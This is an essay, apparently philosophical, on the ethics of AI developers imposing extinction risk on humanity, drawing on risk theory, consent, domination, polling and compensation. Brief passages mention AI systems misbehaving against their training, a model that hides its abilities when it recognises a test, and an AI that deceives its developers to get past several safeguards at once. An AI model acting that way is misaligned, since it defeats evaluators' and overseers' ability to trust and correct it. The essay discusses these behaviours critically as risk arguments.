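McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, explains the difference between roulette and toast by intention. The man with the revolver means to put the sleeper at risk, and the person making toast doesn't. AI developers might welcome this explanation, since they don't want anyone to die. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who can get a slice of toast from someone else if he first plays roulette on his neighbour with one of the 100,000 revolvers. The man only wants the toast, but Smith thinks he acts hardly any better than if he meant to endanger his neighbour.

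Smith proposes another measure of risk, which is how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If someone making toast started a fire that killed a neighbour, people would want to know about the faulty wiring, or why nobody raised the alarm. If the sleeper were shot dead, nobody would ask how it could have happened, however many revolvers the shooter had to choose from. Smith argues that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of someone's action, even when the probability is low. He admits that he only sketches why such a right should exist.

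On this view, the question about superintelligence is whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making such a system pursue the aims people give it. If nobody knows how to do that, a catastrophe might need little special explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that a catastrophe requires a long series of separate failures. People can at least argue about this without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

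### Does it help that developers run the same risk?

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right lapses when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, letting people drive endangers a man who never drives, but he also benefits because lorries deliver his food and he can call an ambulance.

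In 1972, the American legal scholar George Fletcher used a related idea, reciprocity of risk, to decide who should pay for accidents. Drivers on the same road expose one another to roughly the same danger, so none of them can complain merely about being exposed to it. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house has exposed the people inside to a danger they never imposed on him, and Fletcher thought he should pay for the damage. Steigleder doubts that reciprocity justifies even driving, since many pedestrians and cyclists have no car. A defender of reciprocity could count every kind of risk people impose on one another and hope that the totals are equal, but Steigleder thinks it is hard to tell whether they are.

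Extinction risk fits neither Hansson's system nor Fletcher's. Nothing a bus driver in Lagos does puts an AI company's founder in comparable danger. The founder could reply that the public takes part too, by buying AI products that fund the research. But buying a product doesn't endanger the person who makes it, and billions of people exposed to the risk are not customers.

Giving everyone the same permission to risk human extinction would not make that risk reciprocal. Everyone can have the right to drive because the millions of small risks that drivers create leave most people unhurt. But suppose everyone alive were permitted to run a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction once, and only one person in 10,000 did so. Humanity would face 800,000 such risks and have about a 45% chance of surviving them all (0.999999^800,000). Only a few people could ever hold such a permission, so it could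 hardly belong to a system of equal rights.

The fact that a developer would die with everyone else does little to justify the risk he imposes on them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates this with a passenger who is in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger refuses. The driver would die in the crash too, but that gives the passengers no reason to accept the risk.

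The driver's willingness to jump shows only that the bet is worth it to him. A founder who stands to gain billions and a place in history may accept a 10% chance of dying, but someone who can expect cheaper software and possibly some medical advances might not. Knutsson, following Hansson, thinks it is morally worse for someone to pursue a fortune by risking another person's life than by risking his own. A developer who risks both lives has still risked the other person's. Sharing the gains equally would remove part of the complaint, but he would still be the one who decided to take the risk.

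### Steigleder's rule for dangers that nobody controls

Steigleder avoids relying on reciprocity by separating two kinds of danger. He calls one kind risks to freedom. People may generally impose these, because banning them would restrict the person acting more than it protected anyone else. They include chances of harm that is minor or can be fully compensated, such as spilling coffee on a borrowed book that the borrower could replace. They also include grave dangers to individuals that a careful person can control, such as those from driving, if the driver pays attention and obeys the rules, and from gas stoves, if their owners maintain them.

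All other dangers are risks to well-being, and nobody may impose those without sufficient reason. Steigleder includes dangers that nobody can control and dangers that seem controllable but would harm a great many people if they occurred. Extinction and disempowerment fit either description. Unlike a careful driver, a developer therefore can't excuse the danger he imposes simply by saying that his safeguards are good.

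Steigleder allows three kinds of exception. First, people may be exposed to a danger if they agree to it directly and with good information. Whether humanity as a whole could do so is a separate question. Second, a good chance of saving people in an emergency may justify a smaller risk to others. He limits this exception to particular situations, so it doesn't cover an industry that works on AI year after year. Third, a lasting practice may impose serious risks if it prevents greater ones that nothing else could prevent. It must also leave every exposed person's rights better protected overall, and society must look after those who are harmed.

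This last exception would be the most useful to developers. They could say that advanced AI will cure diseases and prevent other disasters, or that a worse company will build it if they don't. Those claims need to be tested separately, but to use the exception, developers would have to show that building superintelligence now is the only way to avoid a greater danger, not merely that it would do a lot of good. And after an extinction, no society would be left to look after anyone. If humanity survived but was permanently disempowered, people could give help only if the AI systems in charge let them.

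Steigleder adds that when the possible harm is catastrophic, people may have to accept precautions that are too strong rather than too weak, unless the precautions themselves carry a risk of catastrophe. He does not develop this exception, but it matters for AI because some people who favour building advanced AI think that stopping would also be dangerous.

### What chance of extinction would be acceptable?

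Even if Steigleder's rule is right, some chances of catastrophe must be too small to matter. Häggström notes that anyone who crosses a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He would not object to a new AI model if its chance of ending civilization were 10⁻³⁰, which is far smaller than the danger of crossing the street.

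In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström asked what Sam Altman, its chief executive, owed to everybody else. He lists three differences between Altman's case and the taxi driver's. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the stakes and the benefits are both vastly larger, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint. This seems right about the unknown probability and the missing permission. It is less clear that the larger stakes call for more restraint, because a technology that saved millions of lives would justify more risk than saving five minutes in traffic.

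Häggström then considers a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." The number rises to 10 billion if we include possible future people, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶. Häggström sympathizes with this reasoning but now thinks it is an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

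Häggström says the figure of 8,000 deaths needs very serious weight, but he doesn't treat it as proof that the risk is forbidden. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd conclusions, a problem known since Blaise Pascal argued that even a slim chance of eternal reward makes it sensible to believe in God. This problem is much less pressing for developers who put the chance at several per cent or more, because those aren't tiny probabilities.

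The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. He gave his own as 2%, arguing that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but he says it is well below the present danger, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

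Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. Suppose each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction. Humanity would then have about a 96% chance of surviving two releases and about a 49% chance of surviving 35 (0.98 to the power 35). With a 1% risk each time, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 69 releases. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to Aaronson's 2%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about one in 1,700.

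This calculation assumes that the releases are independent, and they may not be. Perhaps some undiscovered fact about AI makes all of them safe or all of them dangerous, in which case a 2% risk might stay near 2% however many models came out. Or perhaps nearly all the danger lies in the few systems that reach superintelligence. So the risk over 35 releases could be anywhere from about 2% to about 51%.

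A record of safe releases is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. If each of 35 releases had carried a 2% chance of killing everyone, there would still be about a 50% chance that no catastrophe occurred, and if one had occurred, no one would be left to report it.

### The Trinity test

Häggström cites the first nuclear explosion as a precedent for gambling with everyone's life. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, set it off in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, calculated that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

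Their report concluded that ignition was very unlikely but recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations." The report is from 1946, the year after the test, so the physicists seem to have had some doubt even after the bomb had gone off safely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, went ahead with the test in secret, so the public didn't know there was a decision to make.

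Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, while adding that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

The Manhattan Project had a better excuse for the risk it took than AI developers have. Its physicists had identified the one reaction that worried them and had equations for it, and their calculations strongly indicated that the test was safe. AI developers have no such theory, and some of them think the chance of disaster is substantial. The Trinity physicists' conclusion was correct, but that alone doesn't make the decision to test a good one, just as the pistol being empty didn't excuse the man who fired it.

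### Who has to prove what?

Regulators set numerical limits in some industries. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration says that any failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor's core suffers damage, and one in 100,000 a year that the reactor releases a lot of radiation early in an accident.

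Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages over 1% a year, at least a hundred times the benchmark for core damage. Core damage may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the benchmark for core damage and five times the one for a large release of radiation. Even on this much lower estimate, the yearly risk of extinction is about as high as the risk that American regulators accept of a serious accident at a single reactor.

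The comparison is rough, because engineers can base their figures on records of failed pumps and valves, while AI forecasters rely mostly on judgement. Without reliable probabilities, much depends on who has to prove their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that in science, whoever claims that an effect exists has to prove it. Otherwise researchers would waste years on things that aren't there. A developer could likewise say that critics should first show that the danger is real. But an airline that suspects a serious defect in an engine shouldn't wait for scientific proof before delaying the flight, because an unnecessary delay is better than taking off with a bad engine.

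Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people need more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose he has opened a revolver, checked it carefully and concluded that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, even though a moment earlier he would have said he knew it was unloaded. Hansson also thinks that ordinary people are right to count the chance that the experts are mistaken as part of the risk. In the case of AI, the experts who might be mistaken include sceptics who put the chance of extinction near zero as well as worried insiders.

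Sceptics can object that this brings back the paralysis problem in another form. Anyone can imagine a disaster that might follow from an invention, and if developers had to disprove every one, they could build nothing. Hansson answers that a suspicion must rest on relevant evidence, which scientists should assess as carefully as any other evidence, even if it falls short of full proof.

Häggström argues that a machine far more capable than people is possible, and that it may have goals nobody intended unless its makers prevent it. He also cites experiments in which present AI systems sometimes misbehave in ways their developers have tried to train out of them. This evidence is enough to raise a reasonable suspicion that superintelligence is dangerous, though not to estimate the probability of that danger, and it doesn't justify the same suspicion of simple software such as a spelling checker.

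Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it. Steigleder argues more generally that whoever creates a danger should bear this burden, because they can decide whether to act, while the people exposed can only wait to see what happens. AI developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, so they are better placed to produce the evidence.

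But the developers may not be able to produce it. They mostly rely on testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and Häggström doubts that this can work for the most advanced systems. Testers can't try every situation the model will meet. A model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the testers already know it won't deceive them. Running the model to test it could also be dangerous.

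Engineers have other ways of dealing with dangers they can't quantify. They can remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a flammable material. They can make a bridge strong enough for two or three times its expected load, or put several barriers between a hazard and the people near it. Barriers help most when they fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they were independent, all three would fail only once in a billion times, but one fire in the factory hall could destroy them all. Similarly, an AI system that learned to deceive its developers could get past several safeguards at once.

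Most industries also improve safety by learning from accidents. Before car makers introduced air bags widely around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers redesigned them after studying real crashes. AI developers can learn from smaller failures, but not from an extinction. A developer who can't show beforehand that a superintelligent system is safe would therefore have to leave it unbuilt, even if it might have been harmless.

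## Could humanity consent to the risk, and has it?

A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation, but without that agreement the same act would be an assault. Consent can make it permissible to expose people to grave danger, so the developers of superintelligence would have a good defence if humanity had accepted the risk. It might have done so in four ways. Every exposed person might have agreed after learning what could go wrong. People might have agreed tacitly, by using AI products or living under governments that allow them. They might be willing to agree if asked. Or there might have been collective authorisation, in which a legitimate public procedure gives permission for the whole population.

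The same question comes up about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Some schemes would spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, which would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines what consent could mean for such projects, and most of the difficulties he finds apply to AI too.

### Could each person agree?

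The strictest standard of consent comes from medicine. Doctors used to decide for their patients, assuming they knew best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how a new rule put patients in charge of their own care over the twentieth century. For research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Building a system without knowing whether it will kill people is more like an experiment than a treatment, so the research standard is the natural one to try.

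Informed consent is valid only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, is competent to decide, and acts without coercion or manipulation. Some people have proposed the same requirement for the risks of new technology. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) tests that proposal by comparing medicine and technology.

Wong doubts that anyone could be informed enough to consent to a project whose effects scientists don't understand. This problem is less serious than it looks, because a volunteer in the first trial of a new drug doesn't know the odds either, and she can still consent if the researchers tell her that nobody does. AI developers could likewise tell people that estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to more than 10% and that none is reliable.

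A more serious problem is that people can't opt out. A drug-trial volunteer who refuses goes home without taking the drug, but people who refuse superintelligence are exposed to it anyway, even if they never use a computer. Their agreement therefore doesn't count for much, since refusing would change nothing.

More than two billion people are children, who can't consent for themselves. Parents can agree to a risky operation that a sick child needs, but they normally can't enter a healthy child in a dangerous experiment for other people's benefit. A parent who accepted a risk of extinction on a child's behalf would have to show that the child was better off with the risk than without it.

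People not yet born can't consent or refuse, and Wong notes that a rule requiring their consent would demand the impossible. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks the debate about whether future generations consent to heritable changes to human genes is confused, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. This seems right for AI as well. Every lasting law and every new city affects people who had no say in it, so the missing consent of future people can't be the whole objection. The better objection is that their interests would suffer if humanity were permanently disempowered, because they would be born into a world that people could no longer steer.

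### Have people agreed tacitly?

Silence can count as agreement. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the motion passes. But the people in the room know what is being proposed, know that their silence will count as a yes, and can object without much effort or harm to themselves.

Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and none of these conditions holds for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe agrees only to use a chatbot. She may never have heard that its maker is trying to build superintelligence, and the work will continue if she closes her account. Even a customer who knows her subscription helps fund the work hasn't accepted the danger on her neighbours' behalf.

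Living under a government that permits AI development is even weaker evidence of consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a poor man does not consent to his government merely by staying in his country. He compared the man to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who supposedly accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. People have even less opportunity to refuse the risk of extinction from AI, because moving to another country would not protect them from it.

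Regulators have used a subtler version, which Wong calls implied consent. They infer from the risks people have already accepted that people would accept a new one of similar size. About 40,000 of the 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500, and Americans still drive. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI comes to about one in 20,000 a year. On this reasoning, Americans have already accepted a risk more than twice as large.

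Wong gives several reasons to distrust such inferences. They need an objective measure of when two technologies are equally risky, and they assume that people apply the same values in every area of life and never change them. They also leave the decision to experts, who can infer the public's consent from the measure without asking anyone. A driver who accepts a one-in-8,500 chance of dying in his own car hasn't accepted the same chance that everyone, including his children, will die with him. He also has some control over the risk of driving, because he chooses his speed.

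### Would people agree if someone asked?

A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would presumably want to live. The doctor is relying on hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if able. This is the easiest kind of consent to claim because it doesn't require anyone to actually agree.

Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

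Defenders usually reply that the imagined agreement shows an arrangement is fair, since reasonable people would choose it under fair conditions. Wong answers that the fairness alone would then justify the arrangement, making the consent redundant. He also doubts that any set of conditions would be acceptable to everybody, because a project on this scale could change what it is to live a good life, and people disagree deeply about that. A monk, a venture capitalist and a subsistence farmer might all be reasonable and still want different futures from AI.

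An emergency doctor relies on presumed consent only because her patient can't speak and will die if she waits. Most adults can say for themselves whether they accept the risk from AI. Some developers might say that any rational person would accept it because everyone gains on average, which is a claim about the benefits that needs separate examination. But a developer who thinks people would agree can ask them, and if they say no, he can't overrule them by citing what a more rational version of them would have said.

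### The veto problem

Informed consent includes the right to refuse. In a clinic, a patient's refusal stops only that patient's operation, but if everyone affected by a large project could refuse it, one person could stop it for all the others. Even if only one person in a billion objected to an AI project, there would be about eight objectors. Häggström accepts that a universal veto would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. Yet without a veto, some people are exposed to risks they never agreed to. He quotes Sven Ove Hansson's view that "informed consent" is then out of place, because such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

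Medical consent is also a poor model because a patient says yes or no to the treatment offered. The public might reasonably want to shape the plan for AI before it is put to a vote, for example by asking for medical AI without superintelligence, or for the same work at a slower pace under different management.

One suggested compromise is to give each person power over a decision in proportion to what she stands to lose. A man shouldn't be able to veto the use of a field he never visits when other people need it to survive, but he may have a veto over something that would kill him. This works well for fields, but everyone exposed to extinction stands to lose their life, so everyone would have a veto again. These claims might also conflict. A woman dying of a disease that advanced AI could perhaps cure has her life at stake too, and if she wants AI built and her healthy neighbour wants it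 stopped, they can't both have a veto. Her claim is not quite the same as his, since stopping AI would fail to save her while building it might kill him, but it is strong enough to make an absolute veto look unfair.

Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model for engineering projects that affect whole societies, but he thinks AI companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population at large. That would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand the issue. He writes that "at present, we have none of this."

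Wong reports that David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, who had earlier called for informed consent in geoengineering research, later proposed that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong doesn't endorse this or any rival standard. He argues that the kind of consent people prefer depends on the political order they believe in. Supporters of participatory democracy tend to want explicit agreement, while people who trust representatives may accept less. He warns critics not to conclude that a project is undemocratic just because people can't decide on it directly. So the absence of a worldwide referendum on AI proves little by itself, and the institutions that are supposed to decide in its place matter more.

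### Can some people accept the risk for others?

Suppose Häggström's taxi were a coach with 60 passengers, and 41 of them voted to jump the gap in the bridge. The other 19 could fairly object that a vote shouldn't settle this, because a majority's right to choose where the coach stops for lunch doesn't give it the right to risk their lives.

Democracies do expose minorities to some risk of death. A parliament that raises a speed limit can expect a few more people to die, including people who voted for the other party. A vaccination programme may kill a handful through rare side effects while saving thousands. These decisions are defensible because the danger to each person is small and the same people usually benefit. The alternative would often cause deaths too, so somebody is at risk whichever way the vote goes. If stopping AI were as deadly as building it, a majority vote might be the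 fairest way to choose. Whether stopping would be that deadly depends on the expected benefits of AI and on what rivals would do.

A majority can also change its mind about a speed limit, and the losing side's chance to win the next vote is part of what makes it fair for them to obey. After extinction there would be no next vote, and after permanent disempowerment elections would no longer decide anything that mattered. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent can't normally justify some things, such as slavery. A vote to risk permanently handing over humanity's future comes close to being one of them, because it could take away the voters' power to govern themselves. Many countries require more than a simple majority to amend a constitution, and it would be strange to require less for taking this risk.

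National borders make the difficulty worse. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, under 2% of the people alive. Even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would leave out the other 96% of humanity. Wong describes the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A set of geoengineering principles by Oxford researchers applies it to the climate. Taken literally, the principle would give foreigners a vote on American interest rates. Even under a modest version, one country could not accept a serious risk of death on behalf of another.

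States have disputed before whether one country may impose risks on another's people. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over atmospheric nuclear tests in its Pacific territory, which spread fallout across their region. French voters' support for the tests could not count as consent from people in Australia or New Zealand. France announced the next year that it would stop them, and the court closed the case without ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

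*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It relies on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a grave danger. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope. If the argument is right, a government that lets a domestic company endanger the world fails in a duty to foreigners as well as to its own citizens, and its permission doesn't settle whether the company may impose the risk.

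A treaty would come closer to authorisation by humanity, but many governments that would sign it don't answer to their people. If every state had to agree, any one of some 190 could veto it. An agreement among the countries that build advanced AI and a large share of those that don't would fall short of everyone's consent, but it would be much more than anyone has given so far.

### Living at someone else's discretion

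The republican tradition in political philosophy offers another way to describe the complaint. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the tradition to the Roman idea that a free person can choose as she wishes, regardless of what others want for her. A slave with an indulgent master may do nearly anything, but only as long as the master allows it. Republican philosophers call this domination, and it can exist without interference or mistreatment.

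Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply the idea of domination to risk. In one of their cases, Google was testing self-driving cars on public streets in Chandler, Arizona, and a car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid California's stricter rules, and nothing required them to consult residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm think this wronged the residents even though the car missed the boy. To judge whether imposing a risk dominates people, they consider whether one party has more power, whether the others depend on it for their safety and can't easily get away, and whether its power is arbitrary, meaning that those subject to it don't control it. They don't claim that imposing a risk always dominates someone. A swimming coach exposes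 a pupil to some danger, for example, but the pupil can find another coach.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) extend this account to AI systems by asking who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed. A passenger in a driverless taxi depends on its developer, but he chose to get in and the developer must answer to him. Other road users can do nothing about the taxi except campaign for a ban, so the developer dominates them. Douglas and colleagues think laws can prevent this domination, as can known duties to reduce the risk and account for it afterwards.

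Their examples are taxis and surgical tools, and only part of their remedy carries over to extinction. Nobody would be left to demand an explanation, so the constraints would have to work in advance, through outsiders with the power to inspect a company and stop it. Even if the founder of an AI company is careful and public-spirited and promises to stop if the tests look bad, everyone else is in the position of the slave with the kind master as long as the founder can withdraw that promise at will.

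Domination also explains why people would have a grievance about permanent disempowerment even if AI made them rich. They would keep what they had only as long as the AI systems allowed it.

Not everyone accepts the republican view of freedom, and Pettit is responding to a challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. But the residents of Chandler could make most of their complaint without the word "freedom". A company made a decision about their safety, and they had no way to affect it. For the same reason, a single vote, even a worldwide one, would not be enough. If voters authorised a project in 2027 but could not stop it in 2028, they would depend on its managers as much as before.

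### What have governments and the public said?

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this "a total dereliction of duty", according to Forster (2026), *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Russell directed this charge at governments more than companies. He believes the chief executives would like to stop but can't do so alone, because their investors would replace them.

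His comparison is partly unfair, because the man with the revolver gains nothing useful from the game and AI might do a lot of good. But it is accurate about the bystanders. A police officer who watches the game and does nothing hasn't authorised it on the sleeper's behalf. Similarly, companies may legally build whatever no law forbids, but a government that has never decided whether to accept a chance of extinction hasn't accepted it for its citizens.

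Governments have mostly regulated AI dangers other than extinction. Druzin and colleagues note that President Biden's October 2023 executive order dealt with matters such as fraud, cybersecurity and jobs, and that the Trump administration revoked it. They say the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and requires ways to shut certain systems down, doesn't directly address extinction. They make the same criticism of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) describes India as largely deregulatory and the Trump administration as trying to scrap most state-level AI rules. The three international summits before New Delhi produced only voluntary agreements.

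California came closer to deciding whether to accept the risk. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected to the bill's method, chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost, so his veto doesn't show that he judged the risk worth taking. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but leaves them free to build superintelligence.

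On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An elected president's participation gives it some democratic standing, but he and the companies agreed on how to manage the work, not on whether the public accepts the danger. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, so in republican terms the public still depends on the signatories' goodwill.

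In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a stronger demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Russell, Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The two conditions are separate, so developers would need the public's agreement even if scientists judged superintelligence safe. But the statement doesn't define buy-in, and a majority of Americans, a majority in most countries and a treaty would be very different tests. It is also a petition, so its signatories can't speak for people who didn't sign.

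Polls come closer to asking the public, and they are the best available evidence about what people would agree to.

| Poll | People asked | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent AI superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid developing AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
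| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should government keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows? | 80% yes; 9% preferred the fastest development |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% backed fast, unregulated development |

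Häggström cites news reports of the two YouGov polls as signs of a "silent majority" for slowing down, at least in the West. But three of the four sponsors campaign on AI risk and could choose the questions, and people easily agree that something should be safe before anyone builds it. None of these questions made people weigh a particular chance of extinction against a benefit such as a cure for cancer. Gallup's sponsor is more concerned with American competitiveness than with extinction, so its result is harder to attribute to the sponsor's influence, but the question was about rules in general rather than superintelligence.

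The polls on superintelligence also cover only two countries. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford University reported in its 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. Approving of AI products is very different from accepting a risk of extinction, and online panels in China lean towards educated city dwellers, but the gap is a reason not to assume that Americans' views are typical. Still, the polls are evidence against hypothetical consent, because most people in both countries wanted superintelligence forbidden or delayed, and developers who say that the public would agree have no comparable survey to support them.

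### Did anyone vote on electricity?

Developers can reply that nobody has ever held a referendum on a general-purpose technology. Steam power, electricity and computers spread through the whole economy and changed everyone's life without one. If that was acceptable, critics seem to be holding AI to a new standard.

The comparison with steam engines is a good reply to part of Häggström's case. He says that even a successful AI would upend the labour market, and that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice. Steam engines upended the labour market too, and though weavers perhaps deserved a say, few people now think that inventors needed the public's permission to build them.

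Governments mostly dealt with the dangers of earlier technologies after people had been harmed. After steamboat boiler explosions killed hundreds of passengers, the US Congress tightened boiler inspection rules in 1852 and began licensing steamboat engineers. That approach works when people survive to write the law, but it would do nothing about extinction. AI differs from earlier technologies because a single failure could kill or disempower everybody before anyone could respond. Some of the people developing it expect a serious chance of this, whereas the builders of early steam engines did not think they might end the human race. Irreversible effects and scale are not enough to set AI apart, since burning coal has changed the climate in ways nobody can quickly reverse, and nobody voted on that either, while electricity reached almost everyone. If the sceptics are right that the danger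 of AI killing or disempowering everybody is close to zero, it belongs with steam and electricity, and ordinary legislation is all the public can ask for.

The public has decided whether to allow some dangerous technologies. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier gene-splicing experiments at its universities. It appointed a panel of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists and then recommended letting the work go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal government required. In 1978, Austria held a referendum on its first nuclear power station, which was already built. Just over half the voters voted against it, and the station never opened.

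Neither decision stopped biology or electricity. Voters could similarly rule on superintelligence without restricting chatbots or medical software, so the veto problem threatens progress in general less than it first appears to. But a national vote would not bind other countries. The Austrian vote kept one reactor from starting but had no effect on the reactors in Czechoslovakia, West Germany and Switzerland.

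## Can the people exposed be compensated?

If humanity has not agreed to the risk from superintelligence, AI developers might offer compensation instead. The law sometimes accepts payment in place of permission. A captain caught in a storm may tie his ship to a stranger's dock without asking, but he has to pay for any damage the ship does. AI developers could similarly say that they have no practical way to ask eight billion people for permission, and promise to pay for any harm they cause.

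### May people do anything they are willing to pay for?

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why societies forbid any act when they could allow it as long as the person who does it compensates the victims. He defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the other person had not acted. He assumed that the victim takes reasonable precautions, so a driver who breaks a shop window pays for the glass but not for the stock that rain ruins over the next month because the owner never boarded up the hole.

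Nozick doubted that payment was enough, partly because of who would get the benefits. Suppose a company would pay up to $1 million to run a pipe under a farmer's field, and the farmer would accept anything above $100,000. If they bargain, the price will fall somewhere in between, but if the company may dig first and pay full compensation afterwards, it pays $100,000 and keeps the entire $900,000 gain. Nozick thought this division unfair and arbitrary. He contrasted full compensation with market compensation, the price they would have negotiated, which is usually higher but can't be worked out reliably without an actual negotiation. An AI company that paid people just enough to make up for the danger would likewise keep all the remaining gain.

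Nozick was also concerned about fear. A man might think his neighbour did well to collect $2,000 for a broken arm, but if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month afraid. An attacker could pay his victim extra for the fear, but nobody would pay the people who were afraid and never attacked. Nozick thought this was a good reason to prohibit assault rather than put a price on it. He also noticed that acts that are each too unlikely to cause harm to frighten anyone can still be frightening together, with no one person responsible for the fear. That could describe ten AI companies that each call their own share of the risk small.

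Nozick had other doubts about allowing violations as long as compensation is paid. Such a system uses people as means, some injuries can't be compensated, and the person who caused the harm may not be able to pay. He was most willing to allow payment in place of consent when asking beforehand is impossible or extremely expensive, the act doesn't cause fear, and its benefits are great. He admitted he had no precise rule for how great the benefits must be.

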